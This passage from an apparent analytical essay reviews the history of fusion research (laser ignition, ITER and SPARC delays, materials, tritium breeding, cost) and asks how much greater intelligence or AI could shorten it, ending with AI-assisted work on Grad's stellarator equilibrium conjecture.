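Livermore's early lasers were weak by today's standards. Janus produced 20 joules in 1974, and 40 after engineers added a second beam, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022). Bigger lasers revealed new problems. In the late 1970s, for example, the infrared light of a laser called Shiva created fast electrons that heated the fuel too early, so later lasers converted their light to ultraviolet. The National Ignition Facility, about 50,000 times as energetic as Janus, opened in 2009, roughly seven years late and at about three times the original cost estimate. Auditors for the US Congress blamed the delay and the overrun on poor management and oversight.

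As AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) notes, the facility's goal from the start was a gain above 1. Simulations had suggested that it would ignite its fuel by 2012. It came nowhere near, because the capsules collapsed less evenly than in the simulations and more cold material mixed into the hot fuel. The goal took another ten years:

| Date | Laser energy | Fusion energy | Gain |
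|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 1.8 MJ | 0.014 MJ | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 1.7 MJ | 0.053 MJ | 0.03 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 MJ | 1.3 MJ | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 2.0 MJ | 3.1 MJ | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 MJ | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.1 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 |

The input here is the laser light sent to the target. The laser draws about 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, so even the best shot returned about 3 percent of that.

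Fusion energy rose about 600-fold in less than 12 years while the laser's energy rose by only a sixth. This is the best evidence in fusion's history that better designs and better control help, because the building and most of the equipment stayed the same. It is also a special case, since once the fuel starts to heat itself, a slightly better implosion produces far more energy, as when the yield jumped eightfold between spring and August 2021, according to R&D World.

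Slides by Omar Hurricane of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory give several reasons for the progress. No unknown physics stood in the way, and ignition happened about where theory predicted. But the implosions were more sensitive to tiny flaws in the targets and laser than anyone had thought. The designs that promised the highest gains didn't work as expected, and all the breakthroughs came from less ambitious ones. Extra laser energy also helped a great deal. A new fused-silica shield, which protects the laser's optics from debris, made part of that increase possible, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) calls it critical to delivering more than two megajoules.

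The record shot shows how much the details of the target and laser affect fusion yield. An improved target design produced 5 megajoules in February 2025, then 8.6 in April with nearly the same laser energy, which was still the record in March 2026. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a higher-quality target and better laser delivery. Gordon Brunton, the facility's director, attributes the design's performance to a different way of adding a second material to the capsule wall, which seems to make the implosion less sensitive to imperfections (Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*).

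Money has since become a problem again. Brunton reports that debris damaged the optics because funding for refurbishment came late, so operators had to limit the laser to 1.9 megajoules. If funding arrives on time, an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules should produce more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy from 2032.

### Budgets and the 1976 plan

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan that tied the date of a demonstration fusion plant to the level of funding. With the largest budget that officials thought researchers could use effectively, the plant would run in 1990. Three smaller budgets put the date at 1993, 1998 and 2005. At the lowest level, which kept funding roughly where it was, the plant might never be built.

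Actual budgets stayed near the lowest level until the mid-1980s and then fell below it. The United States spent about $470 million on magnetic fusion in 1984 and about $230 million in 1997, a fall of two-thirds after inflation. By 2024 spending had risen to $790 million, still only a little over half the 1984 figure after inflation. Congress passed a law in 1980 calling for a demonstration plant around the year 2000, but it never provided the money.

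Cuts of this size stopped several projects. Livermore spent more than $350 million on a magnetic device called MFTF-B and finished building it in 1986, but the government shut it down before anyone ran an experiment on it. TFTR closed in 1997, and Congress refused to pay for a successor.

Private investors have recently put much more money into fusion. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, counted about $2 billion of investment in fusion companies in 2021 and nearly $10 billion by mid-2025. CFS alone raised $1.8 billion in 2021, $863 million in 2025 and another $1 billion in 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). Germany's Proxima Fusion raised €411 million for Alpha, a stellarator meant to produce net fusion energy, as *Fusion over coal and steel* reports. In August 2026 Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research campus in New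 Mexico (NNSA, 2026).

### ITER

ITER was supposed to be the step after JET and TFTR. American and Soviet leaders backed an international project in 1985, but the members rejected the first full design as too expensive in the late 1990s, and the United States left for several years. France and Japan competed for the site until 2005, so it was chosen 20 years after the leaders backed the project.

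When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to cost about €5 billion and to start in 2016. A 2016 schedule moved the start to 2025, and one from 2024 moved it to 2034, with deuterium–tritium experiments in 2039. The cost is now above €20 billion, but nobody knows the exact figure because members mostly contribute parts instead of cash.

The causes of ITER's delay are well documented. An outside review in 2013 criticized the project's management and slow decisions. Later, engineers found that sections of the vacuum vessel didn't fit together accurately enough for welding and that cooling pipes had cracked. The members had divided up the manufacturing for political reasons, which made the parts harder to fit together. The pandemic and questions from the French nuclear regulator added to the delay. None of these problems came from a mistake about plasma, and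 lack of money doesn't explain them well either.

Assembly has gone better under the new schedule. Workers installed the sixth of nine large tokamak modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and Europe delivered its last section of the vacuum vessel in October (World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026)). They installed the seventh module on 25–26 November 2026, in a 24-hour operation with a load of about 1,400 tonnes. The crew had less than five centimetres of clearance on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Xinhua (2026) reports that the last two modules should follow by the second quarter of 2027.

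### SPARC, ARC and the companies' dates

CFS expects its SPARC tokamak to achieve similar conditions in a much smaller machine. Wurzel and Hsu's projections imply a triple product of about 6.2 × 10²¹ for SPARC and 7.4 × 10²¹ for ITER, both roughly eight or nine times TFTR's record. The difference in size comes from the magnets. A field of strength B can hold a plasma pressure that rises with B², and at a given temperature, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the square of the pressure:

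fusion power per cubic metre ∝ B⁴

SPARC's magnetic field is about 12.2 tesla and ITER's is 5.3, so at the same ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, each cubic metre of SPARC's plasma would produce about 28 times as much fusion power as ITER's.

Ordinary superconductors stop working in such strong fields. In 1986 physicists discovered materials that keep superconducting in them, but manufacturers could not make enough good tape for fusion magnets until the 2010s. CFS and MIT tested a full-size magnet in 2021. The idea of using a stronger field was decades old, as the Alcator machines show, but the tape, developed mostly outside fusion research, made it practical on a larger scale.

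CFS had planned to run SPARC in 2025 and now plans to run it in 2027. In an August post on the company's blog, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) predicted that SPARC would be the next machine after Livermore's laser to produce net fusion energy. SPARC's gain, like JET's, will be measured against the heating power.

The first power plant, ARC, should follow in Virginia in the early 2030s. In June 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers in the *Journal of Plasma Physics* that it says validate ARC's physics, but no machine has yet tested their predictions under ARC's conditions. August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?* that CFS has applied to connect ARC to the grid in the 2030s. The plant's target date has hardly moved since 2018, when the company's founders hoped to have a plant within 15 years, so SPARC's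 two-year delay has left less time between the experiment and the plant.

Other companies have missed their dates too:

| Company | Earlier target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | In 2014, a prototype within five years | The company dropped the project |
| General Fusion | In 2021, a demonstration plant in Britain by 2025 | The company built a smaller machine in Canada instead and laid off staff in 2025 for lack of money |
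| Helion | In 2021, net electricity from its Polaris machine in 2024 | Polaris started around the end of 2024, and Helion hadn't announced net electricity by early 2026 |

These are some of the best-known promises, and companies raising money have a reason to sound optimistic. The missed dates are therefore better evidence of how much to trust announcements than of how hard fusion is.

### Ten delays and their causes

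The following count includes the largest delays, with the main cause of each:

| Delay | Main cause | Failure of understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor results from most devices of the 1950s and 1960s | Plasmas leaked heat faster than expected | Yes |
| Decades of building larger lasers | Early theory greatly underestimated the energy needed | Yes |
| TFTR's failure to break even | Strong heating made the plasma leak faster | Yes |
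| No laser ignition in 2012 | Simulations were too optimistic | Yes |
| MFTF-B's closure before its first experiment | Money | No |
| Four decades without a larger tokamak than JET | Money and international politics | No |
| The National Ignition Facility's late completion | Management | No |
| Wendelstein 7-X's late completion | Manufacturing problems | No |
| ITER's delay from 2016 to 2034 | Management and defective parts | No |
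| SPARC's delay from 2025 to 2027 | Building a new kind of machine | No |

SPARC hasn't produced a plasma yet, so plasma behaviour can't have caused its delay. Some of the other judgements are less certain. For example, better theory might have led to a cheaper design than ITER and avoided much of the argument over money. Dividing the history differently would also change the count.

Greater intelligence could plausibly have shortened all four failures of understanding, but in each case researchers discovered or corrected the mistake with experiments. The facility at Livermore is the most informative example because its designers had some of the world's best physicists and fastest computers, and their simulations were still wrong. A more capable team might have noticed before 2012 how sensitive the implosions were, or needed fewer shots afterwards to find a less sensitive design.

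Greater intelligence might also have shortened some of the other six delays. Someone much more intelligent might have organized ITER better or designed coils for Wendelstein 7-X that were easier to make. Persuading Congress to pay for TFTR's successor would have been harder.

### Too little money or diminishing returns?

The 1976 plan, often cited by people who think governments underfunded fusion, is good evidence that officials knew they were choosing a slow path, and MFTF-B and TFTR are clear cases of machines closed for lack of money. But the plan's dates were forecasts, made before researchers discovered that strong heating makes plasmas leak faster. That problem would probably have delayed even the best-funded programme. Disappointing results, together with cheap oil, may also have contributed to the cuts, so slow progress may have been partly a cause of low budgets as well as a result.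 The National Ignition Facility and ITER also had long delays despite large budgets.

Fusion research also shows diminishing returns. The record triple product grew by 58 percent a year from 1969 to 1984 and by 17 percent a year from 1984 to 1995, with continuous compounding. Adjusted for inflation, American spending on magnetic fusion averaged about the same in both periods, so research productivity fell roughly threefold. It fell further if we include Europe and Japan, whose programmes were growing. In the earlier growth equation, the American figures give a β of about 0.2, similar to the value for computer chips.

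This is too small to explain why the record stopped rising. With the same β and spending at its 1984–95 average, the record would have reached ITER's projected level around 2016. That date is only an illustration, because progress in fusion comes in jumps, one large machine at a time. But if diminishing returns were the only cause, we would expect slower growth after 1995, and the tokamak record didn't grow at all. It more likely stopped rising because nobody built the next machine.

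Diminishing returns may help explain why nobody did. Making tokamaks bigger had worked well, but the next step in size cost so much that only a group of governments could pay for it, and they took decades to agree and build. New, stronger magnets have since offered a cheaper way to take the same step. If SPARC works, these magnets will have made up for much of the rising cost.

Both readings are therefore partly right, but the history can't show how much each obstacle slowed fusion research, because there was no otherwise identical programme with much more money or much abler physicists to compare it with. A lack of understanding can't have been the only obstacle, because finished machines sat unused and correctly designed ones took decades to build. Lack of money and slow construction can't have been the only obstacles either, because the National Ignition Facility had a working laser for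 more than a decade before its scientists learned how to reach a gain of 1 with it.

SPARC will soon allow a more useful comparison between prediction and result. In 2020 its designers published a predicted gain of about 11, or above 2 under more pessimistic assumptions. A result near 11 would suggest that theory is now good enough to skip some intermediate machines, as people who expect large benefits from more intelligence need it to be. If SPARC falls well short for reasons nobody foresaw, researchers will still need large experiments to find their mistakes.

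## The work that remains before a fusion power plant

Even if SPARC performs as its designers predict, most of a power plant will still be untested. SPARC won't breed its own fuel or generate electricity, and it won't run long enough to wear out its walls. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026), to which more than 800 scientists and engineers contributed, sorts the unsolved problems into six areas. Only one is mainly about confining the plasma. The others are structural materials, the parts that face the plasma, the fuel cycle, the blanket that breeds tritium, and the engineering of the whole plant. Better thinking could shorten the work in all six, but by very different amounts.

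### Burning plasma and exhaust heat

Plasma physics is probably where better thinking would save the most time. A power plant needs a burning plasma, which gets more than half its heat from its own fusion reactions. The helium nuclei produced by these reactions carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so at a scientific gain of 5 they supply as much heat as the outside heaters, and at a gain of 10 they supply twice as much. In magnetic devices they have supplied only about 10 percent of the heat, for a few seconds. The U.S. Department of Energy considers it an open question whether the helium nuclei will stay in the plasma long enough to heat it.

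A much more capable physicist might predict the answer, and AI simulators already speed up some of the calculations. Most of the delay comes from building a machine that can test the prediction. Once that machine exists, testing is quick because each plasma lasts seconds or minutes.

Exhaust heat is a harder problem. In a tokamak, heat and helium leave the plasma through the divertor, a set of armoured surfaces where the outermost magnetic field lines end. In a compact power plant, more than 10 gigawatts of heat per square metre would flow along those lines if nothing spread it out. Even spread out, the heat reaching the armour would be 10 to 20 megawatts per square metre continuously, up to a third of what each square metre of the Sun's surface gives off. Operators can add gases that radiate the heat away before it reaches the armour, but too much gas spoils the core of the plasma.

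Nobody has demonstrated a divertor that can handle a pilot plant's exhaust. With more intelligence, researchers could find better shapes and gas mixtures on a computer. Engineers would then have to heat and cool real tungsten parts many times, because cracks and erosion build up gradually. They can do much of this on test stands without fusion reactions, so the tests don't have to wait for a power plant.

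### Materials that survive fusion neutrons

When a 14.1 MeV neutron hits an iron atom in steel, it can knock the atom out of place, and that atom can then knock out others. Physicists measure the damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times each atom has been knocked out of its position. Most displaced atoms soon settle into vacant positions. The remaining gaps and stray atoms gather into defects that make the steel harder and more brittle, and sometimes cause it to swell.

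Fast neutrons also change some atoms into other elements, releasing helium. Helium hardly dissolves in steel, so it collects in bubbles, often along the boundaries between the metal's crystals, where it makes cracking easier. Engineers measure helium content in atomic parts per million (appm), the number of helium atoms per million atoms of metal.

Calculations for DEMO, a planned European demonstration plant, show how quickly this would happen. *Developing Structural, High-heat flux and Plasma Facing Materials* (2014) assumes 15 dpa and 220 appm of helium per full-power year (a year of running without a break) in the steel nearest the plasma. *Neutron-induced dpa, transmutations, gas production, and helium embrittlement of fusion materials* (2013) gives a lower helium figure, up to 140 appm a year in iron, and adds that about 400 appm changes how irradiated steel fractures. At these rates,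 the first wall would reach 400 appm in 1.8 to 2.9 full-power years. ITER will provide little experience of such damage, because its lifetime dose will be about 1 dpa, according to Monasterio-Guillot and Ibarra (2025) in *IFMIF-DONES*.

Fission reactors can displace atoms just as well, and American researchers have used them to test materials for more than 40 years. But most fission neutrons have too little energy to produce helium from iron. *Scoping of material response under DEMO neutron irradiation* (2016) calculates that iron would gain about 100 appm of helium a year in DEMO, and 1 appm or less a year in three types of fission reactor. A sample would need at least 400 years in one of those reactors to collect 400 appm. By then it would have far more displacement damage than a fusion wall with the same amount of helium.

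A faster substitute may be to hit samples with protons, as *Intermediate energy proton irradiation* (2020) proposes. The protons produce helium and hydrogen in amounts closer to those in a fusion plant, though it is hard to match both gases at once. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a better thinker to find this sort of shortcut. Researchers would still need some samples from a realistic neutron source to check whether the substitute's results are accurate.

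IFMIF-DONES, a facility under construction at Escúzar in southern Spain, should provide such samples. Its accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei into a curtain of liquid lithium, and the collisions will release fast neutrons into small pieces of metal behind it. The best positions will receive 20 dpa per full-power year but have a total volume of only 130 cubic centimetres. With the accelerator running 70 percent of the time, these samples will receive 14 dpa per calendar year:

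calendar years needed = target dose / (20 dpa per year × 0.7)

| Dose | Time at full power in DEMO's first wall | Time in the best positions at IFMIF-DONES |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dpa | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 50 dpa | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 75 dpa | 5 years | 5.4 years |
| 450 dpa | 30 years | 32 years |

The last row shows the dose over a plant's whole life, but designers expect to replace the first wall several times, so the doses in the middle rows matter more. The test source causes damage at about the same rate as a power plant would, so testing a wall for five years of service takes about five years. Samples in the outermost positions would receive only 0.35 dpa a year and would need more than 140 years to reach 50 dpa.

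The facility also has to be built, which is expected to take about ten years according to World Nuclear News' *Construction of fusion materials testing facility under way*. Work on the main building started in August 2026, according to Nova Ciencia's *El Comité de Gobierno del IFMIF-Dones se reúne en Escúzar* (2026). In *Overview of the DONES Experimental Programme*, Ibarra, Cara and colleagues (2025) expect regular operation in 2034, so even the best-placed samples would probably not reach 50 dpa before late 2037. Engineers would then have to examine them. The draft test programme includes several rounds of irradiation and extends to 2050.

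Better thinking could help researchers choose more promising alloys and learn more from each sample. It would do less to raise the dose rate, which depends on hardware. Monasterio-Guillot and Ibarra consider a second accelerator the most effective way to speed up the programme, since it would double the speed of irradiation.

A first power plant needn't wait for all these results. The U.S. Department of Energy is aiming for design rules that would initially cover a lifetime of three to five years, and operators could replace parts before they reached an untested dose. Weak materials would then make the plant more expensive to run but wouldn't prevent its construction.

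### Breeding tritium

Deuterium is plentiful in seawater, but tritium has a half-life of only about 12 years and hardly occurs in nature. Most of the civilian supply is a by-product of heavy-water fission reactors, many of them in Canada. Stephen Wheeler of the UK Atomic Energy Authority told Science|Business that there is perhaps 25–30 kg in stock worldwide, at $30,000 to $40,000 per gram. A one-gigawatt fusion plant would use about 125 kg a year, according to ITER figures in Nuclear Engineering International, so the world's stock would run it for less than three months.

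The plant therefore has to make its own tritium. The single neutron from each fusion reaction can produce one new tritium nucleus if it hits a nucleus of lithium-6. The tritium breeding ratio, the number of new tritium nuclei per tritium nucleus burned, has to be greater than 1 because some tritium decays or gets stuck in the equipment, and new plants need a supply to start with. The U.S. Department of Energy has set a target above 1.1.

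Reaching that target is difficult because the plant's structure absorbs some neutrons and others escape through gaps in the blanket. Designers compensate by adding beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when a fast one hits them. They may also need lithium enriched in lithium-6. Only 7.6 percent of natural lithium is lithium-6, and Ian Chapman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority has suggested that a blanket would need about 40 percent, according to Physics World's *The fusion industry must rise to its tritium challenge*.

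Small differences in the ratio have large effects. With a ratio of 1.1, a plant burning 125 kg a year would have 12.5 kg left over before losses, more than the 10 kg that Wheeler thinks a new plant might need to start up. With a ratio of 0.95, the same plant would have to buy about 6 kg a year for roughly $200 million, and would by itself use up today's world stock in four or five years.

The fuel also has to pass through the plasma many times, since only about 1 percent of it burns on each pass. To burn 125 kg of tritium in a year, the plant has to inject about 34 kg every day, more than the world's stock. This is possible only if its pumps and purifiers return the unburned fuel within hours. If a round trip takes four hours, nearly 6 kg is in the system at any moment. Better thinking could help a lot, because doubling the share that burns on each pass would halve the tritium the plant needs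 in circulation.

No one has yet built and validated a fusion blanket, even at small scale. A proper test needs intense fusion neutrons over a large area for months or years, and no existing machine produces them. JET's record run of 69 megajoules burned only about 0.12 milligrams of tritium, so even a perfect blanket could have bred only about that much. IFMIF-DONES might breed about 50 milligrams of tritium in a small test unit during its start-up phase, which a one-gigawatt plant would burn in 13 seconds. ITER will test small blanket modules, but it isn't due to start deuterium–tritium experiments until 2039.

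A full-scale test therefore needs something close to a power plant, and that plant needs a working blanket to produce its tritium. Developers can separately test many of the parts, such as lithium pumps, tritium filters and small blocks of breeding material. Better thinking would help with the neutron calculations and blanket layout. It would probably save less time in measuring how much tritium leaks through hot, irradiated metal after years of use.

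### Magnets, lasers and repairs

For a power plant, the magnets that make SPARC possible will have to become cheaper and keep working under neutron bombardment. Laser fusion is further from a working power plant. Livermore's laser fires about once a day on average, while a plant might need ten shots a second, which would use 864,000 precisely made targets a day. The U.S. Department of Energy wants developers to build a single laser beamline first, as Livermore did before its full facility, and to reach an electrical efficiency above 10 percent.

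Greater intelligence could lead to simpler magnets and lasers and better ways to manufacture them. Rare defects would still take time to appear, but a factory could make and test many copies at once. Magnets and lasers should therefore improve faster than anything that depends on a single large machine.

More intelligence could also help with maintenance. The inside of a fusion plant will be too radioactive for people to enter, so robots will have to remove heavy parts and fit new ones. Engineers can practise this on full-size models that aren't radioactive, and more capable robots could learn the work much faster.

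Helium makes some repairs harder than models predict. *ARC* (2014), an early design study for the plant that Commonwealth Fusion Systems now plans, cites initial tests in which steel became difficult to reweld at about 1 atomic part per million of helium. The steel nearest the plasma in DEMO would pass that level in less than two days at full power. Designers could use bolts instead of welds or put the joints behind thick shielding, but either solution would still need tests on irradiated parts.

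### Licensing, construction and cost

In February 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed regulating fusion machines under an expanded version of its rules for radioactive by-product materials. Fusion plants contain no uranium or plutonium and can't have a runaway chain reaction, so these rules should be lighter than those for fission reactors. But new types of machine can be slow to license. Spain has no safety standards that fully fit IFMIF-DONES, so its team has adapted the rules for nuclear facilities, which requires extensive documentation and analysis. AI could probably do much of that paperwork in days, but it couldn't supply measured failure rates for parts that nobody has operated.

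Construction times seem easier to shorten than irradiation times. China often finishes a fission reactor in about six years, while the two newest reactors in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took more than ten. Most of that gap probably comes from experience, supply chains and management, all of which better thinking could improve. But nobody has finished a modern reactor in a few months, and the first fusion plants will have parts that no supplier has made before.

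The plant must then compete with other sources of electricity. Fusion fuel should be cheap, so the price of the electricity will depend mostly on what the plant costs to build and how much of the time it runs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a one-gigawatt plant costs $8 billion and its owners have to pay 8 percent of that each year. If the plant runs 85 percent of the time, those payments alone come to $86 per megawatt-hour. If replacing its walls keeps it shut half the time, they come to $146. A design that halved the construction cost would bring the $86 down to $43.

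Greater intelligence may therefore help fusion most by reducing its cost, because designers have so much freedom to simplify. Success is also hardest to predict here, because the same intelligence could make solar panels, batteries and fission reactors cheaper, which would lower the price that fusion has to beat.

### An invented schedule

The following schedule is an invention, not a forecast. Suppose a fusion plant is 20 years away. Analysis and design take 8 of those years, and the other 12 consist of 6 years of building, 4 of irradiation and 2 of licensing, one after another. Instant thinking would save 8 years, so the plant would arrive in 12 years:

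speed-up = 20 / 12 = about 1.7

This is Amdahl's law again. But a better planner would also rearrange the other work:

| Change, added to those above it | Time to the plant | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Instant thinking | 12 years | 1.7 times |
| Irradiate materials during construction | 8 years | 2.5 times |
| Build twice as fast | 6 years | 3.3 times |
| Irradiate twice as fast | 5 years | 4 times |
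| License twice as fast | 4 years | 5 times |

Building twice as fast saves only two years here because the four-year irradiation then takes longer than construction. Changing the plan saves as much time in total as instant thinking does, but it requires money and equipment as well as ideas. For example, a company that builds before the irradiation results arrive may have to replace an expensive part. A tenfold speed-up would require finishing everything in two years.

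The time saved also depends on when engineers do their analysis. If they did 4 of their 8 years of analysis while waiting for construction or tests, instant thinking would shorten the project by only the other 4.

### Could intelligence change the path?

People who expect more from intelligence can reply that the schedule assumes today's route to a power plant. More intelligent minds might choose a different route, and they could do so in at least five ways.

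The first task is to improve simulation. Xie Huasheng, a fusion theorist who founded the Beijing start-up VeloAlpha in April 2026, told Chen that today's programs are accurate but computationally demanding, fast but unreliable, or too crude to guide the next reactor (*Chinese start-up tackles fusion energy software bottleneck with help of AI*, 2026). His company wants fusion developers to test designs on a computer before building them, as chip designers do.

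Chip designers can trust their programs because manufacturers have measured enormous numbers of real transistors. Fusion developers would need similar evidence to trust theirs, especially correct predictions published before an experiment. SPARC can provide this evidence for burning plasma, and IFMIF-DONES for damaged steel. The current plan for IFMIF-DONES calls for nearly 700 specimens, including about 150 with doses above 35 dpa. A very good simulation might make many of these unnecessary, but researchers would probably still have to irradiate a few to the full dose before relying on it.

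Smaller machines could save more time. The vacuum vessel in the *ARC* design contains 85 tonnes of solid material, compared with more than 2,000 tonnes in ITER's. Its designers expected the vessel to survive at least 6 to 12 months and planned magnets that could be taken apart so that workers could replace it. Each used vessel would show how its materials had aged under real fusion neutrons, so the plant could avoid a slow test by doubling as a test facility.

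However, a compact machine concentrates heat and neutrons on a smaller wall. Replacing the vessel every 6 to 12 months for 30 full-power years would use 2,550 to 5,100 tonnes of vessels, more than the mass of ITER's single vessel, and all of it would become radioactive. To show that this approach works, a company would have to run a compact machine at high power and replace its vessel quickly and cheaply.

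A wealthier programme could also build several designs at once, as the Manhattan Project did. Thirteen companies gave the U.S. Department of Energy timelines for demonstration machines or power plants, and a failure at one needn't delay the others. The department says a shortage of capital still limits the pace of fusion development in the United States, so more money would probably help even without better thinking. But if each plant needed 10 kg of tritium to start, today's stock would supply only two or three. Building plants in parallel would therefore depend on an early plant showing that it can breed a surplus.

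Other fuels could avoid much of the work on neutrons and tritium. The reaction between ordinary hydrogen and boron releases almost no neutrons, and the U.S. Department of Energy suggests that such fuels may offer the greatest cost savings. But this reaction needs temperatures of more than a billion degrees, and the plasma would lose most or all of its fusion power as X-rays. Deuterium and helium-3 are easier to fuse, but helium-3 is scarce, and some of the deuterium nuclei fuse with one another and release neutrons. Supporters of either fuel would have to show that a plasma can stay hot enough for long enough to produce net energy, which is a harder problem than the materials problem they hope to avoid.

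Finally, AI and robots might make construction much faster. Factories could build standard sections while workers prepared the site, and better planning could prevent problems like the ill-fitting parts that delayed ITER. The evidence would be a series of plants, each built faster than the last and still passing its inspections. Nothing in physics requires a reactor to take six or ten years to build, so this is one of the more plausible ways for intelligence to shorten the schedule. But the first plant wouldn't benefit if engineers had to build several before they learned to build them quickly.

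## What AI has done on fusion problems

By late 2026, AI had helped disprove a 59-year-old conjecture about magnetic fields, controlled plasmas in working tokamaks, and sped up some of the calculations used to design new machines. The disproof got the most attention, but it probably matters least for how soon anyone builds a fusion power plant.

### Grad's conjecture

In a magnetic device, the hot plasma pushes outwards and the magnetic field pushes back. The plasma is in equilibrium if the two forces balance at every point:

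J × B = ∇p

B is the magnetic field, J is the electric current in the plasma, and ∇p describes how steeply the pressure p changes from place to place. One consequence is that every field line stays on a surface of constant pressure. In a good device, these surfaces are ring-shaped tubes nested one inside another.

Since the 1960s, physicists have had exact formulas for such equilibria in perfectly round rings, such as an idealized tokamak. A stellarator isn't perfectly round. Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, for example, repeats its shape five times around the ring, so it looks the same after a fifth of a turn but not after a smaller one. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad called it "very unlikely" that smooth equilibria exist in general without a symmetry. Other mathematicians later made this conjecture precise. In their version, if a smooth equilibrium has nested pressure surfaces and belongs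 to a continuous family of different equilibria, it must have one of three symmetries: reflection in a plane, rotation by any angle, or a screw-like motion.

Grad had a good reason to think so. On some pressure surfaces, each field line closes on itself after a whole number of turns. If the pressure changes across such a surface, the current along the field lines generally becomes infinite. To prevent this, dividing each small piece of a closed line's length by the field strength there and adding up the results must give the same total for every line on the surface. In a round ring this happens automatically, because the lines on a surface are all copies of one another. In a stellarator, designers would have to arrange the field carefully to achieve it, on surfaces that usually lie arbitrarily close together.

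People built stellarators despite the conjecture. Wendelstein 7-X ran for years without a proof that the exact equilibria its designers were approximating could exist. But if Grad was right, some of the field's most important programs were approximating equilibria that could not exist. *Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture* (Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) notes that two widely used design programs, VMEC and DESC, assume nested surfaces and look for the best approximate balance of forces. Another program, SPEC, lets the pressure change in steps.

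### How the conjecture fell

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues disproved it in September 2026. Starting in July, they set up the problem and wrote a detailed plan for the proof themselves. They then used language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to fill in technical details, help with calculations and point out where the plan was too vague. With continuous guidance from the three mathematicians, the same models wrote most of a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

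Their proof starts from a known equilibrium, an endless straight column of plasma whose oval cross-section tilts back and forth along its length. They bend the column into a ring of N identical pieces. Bending upsets the balance of forces, but a ring with more pieces is larger and bends more gently. They prove that for every large enough N, a small correction restores the balance. This refutes the conjecture, but the resulting plasma is not much like a stellarator's, because the field lines go round the ring the short way and the field vanishes along the ring's central line.

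Within days, *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) gave explicit formulas for fields that do go round the long way. Its acknowledgements state that Landreman, a physicist at the University of Maryland, discovered the solutions using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, used the model to draft parts of the text, and confirmed all the equations by hand. They don't describe how much guidance the model needed.

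The simpler of the two solutions comes from stretching a round one. Imagine a bead that moves along a field line, with a velocity equal to the field at each point. In one particular round field, a special case of a solution published in 1968, the bead accelerates as if springs were pulling it towards the centre:

acceleration in the x, y and z directions = −x, −y, −4z

Here x and y are horizontal positions and z is height. The pull in each direction depends only on the distance in that direction, and it is proportional to that distance. Now stretch the whole field by 22 percent along x and shrink it by 29 percent along y. Every bead's distance and acceleration along x both grow by 22 percent, so the spring law still holds, and the same is true along y. The pressure that balances the new field is:

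p = constant − (x² + y² + 4z² + B²)/2

The stretched field is no longer round, and its surfaces also have a different central line from the old field's. This is possible because every field line in this example closes after one trip round the ring, which leaves some freedom in how the lines group into surfaces. The new pressure determines the grouping. Seen from above, the new central line is still a circle, but it rises and falls twice on the way round, by a quarter of the original ring's radius.

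In Landreman's second solution, the twist of the field lines varies from surface to surface, so some lines close on themselves and others never do, which is the situation that worried Grad. But the variation can be tiny. In one worked example, lines near the centre make 2.2869 short-way turns per long-way trip, and lines at the edge make 2.2878.

The first solution is good evidence that ideas can be the limiting input, at least in pure theory. The round field it starts from was published a year after Grad's conjecture, and a physicist can check the stretching step in a few lines. Nobody had to wait for an experiment or a faster computer. But perhaps few people had looked for such a formula, and we hear more about the problems AI solves than about those it doesn't.

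### Further solutions and wrong headlines

Landreman's paper ended with a list of open questions, and Google DeepMind researchers gave both to a small team of AI agents running on Gemini 4. Landreman joined the researchers as a co-author. *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (Issan, Citrin and colleagues, 2026) presents new solutions that are modifications of Landreman's. One adds a term that makes the starting field lopsided from top to bottom before it is stretched. The agents produced promising candidates within hours. The human authors chose the problem, steered the agents, ran several rounds of critical review and rederived every result themselves. Their paper is dated 7 October, about a week after Landreman's, so checking and writing probably took much longer than finding the candidates.

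Some news coverage wrongly credited Gemini with the refutation itself. *'It's over, AI won'* (Udinmwen, 2026), published on TechRadar on 20 October, had a headline claiming that Gemini 4 Argon had shattered the conjecture in a few hours. Qué! made the same mistake eight days later with the headline *Gemini 4 Argon tumba en horas una conjetura de fusión nuclear* (2026). The conjecture had already been refuted in September, and *GPT-6 Astra Pro помогла опровергнуть 59-летнюю гипотезу о невозможности сложных стеллараторов* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported Landreman's result on the Russian site iXBT on 30 September.

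These first explicit solutions all repeat twice round the ring, whereas most stellarators repeat at least three times. Issan, José and colleagues (2026), in *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods*, again used Gemini 4 agents to find formulas for any number of repeats. A week later, de Lacy and Sato (2026), in *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group*, gave a solution with no symmetry at all. They build the field outwards from a circular central line as an infinite series, and add a small disturbance that makes the cross-sections slightly triangular by varying amounts. The full series is exact, but it has to be cut off to calculate numbers. With 18 degrees of terms, the largest error they found in the force balance was about a millionth of a percent on a surface near the centre and 3.6 percent on the outermost surface they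 tested.

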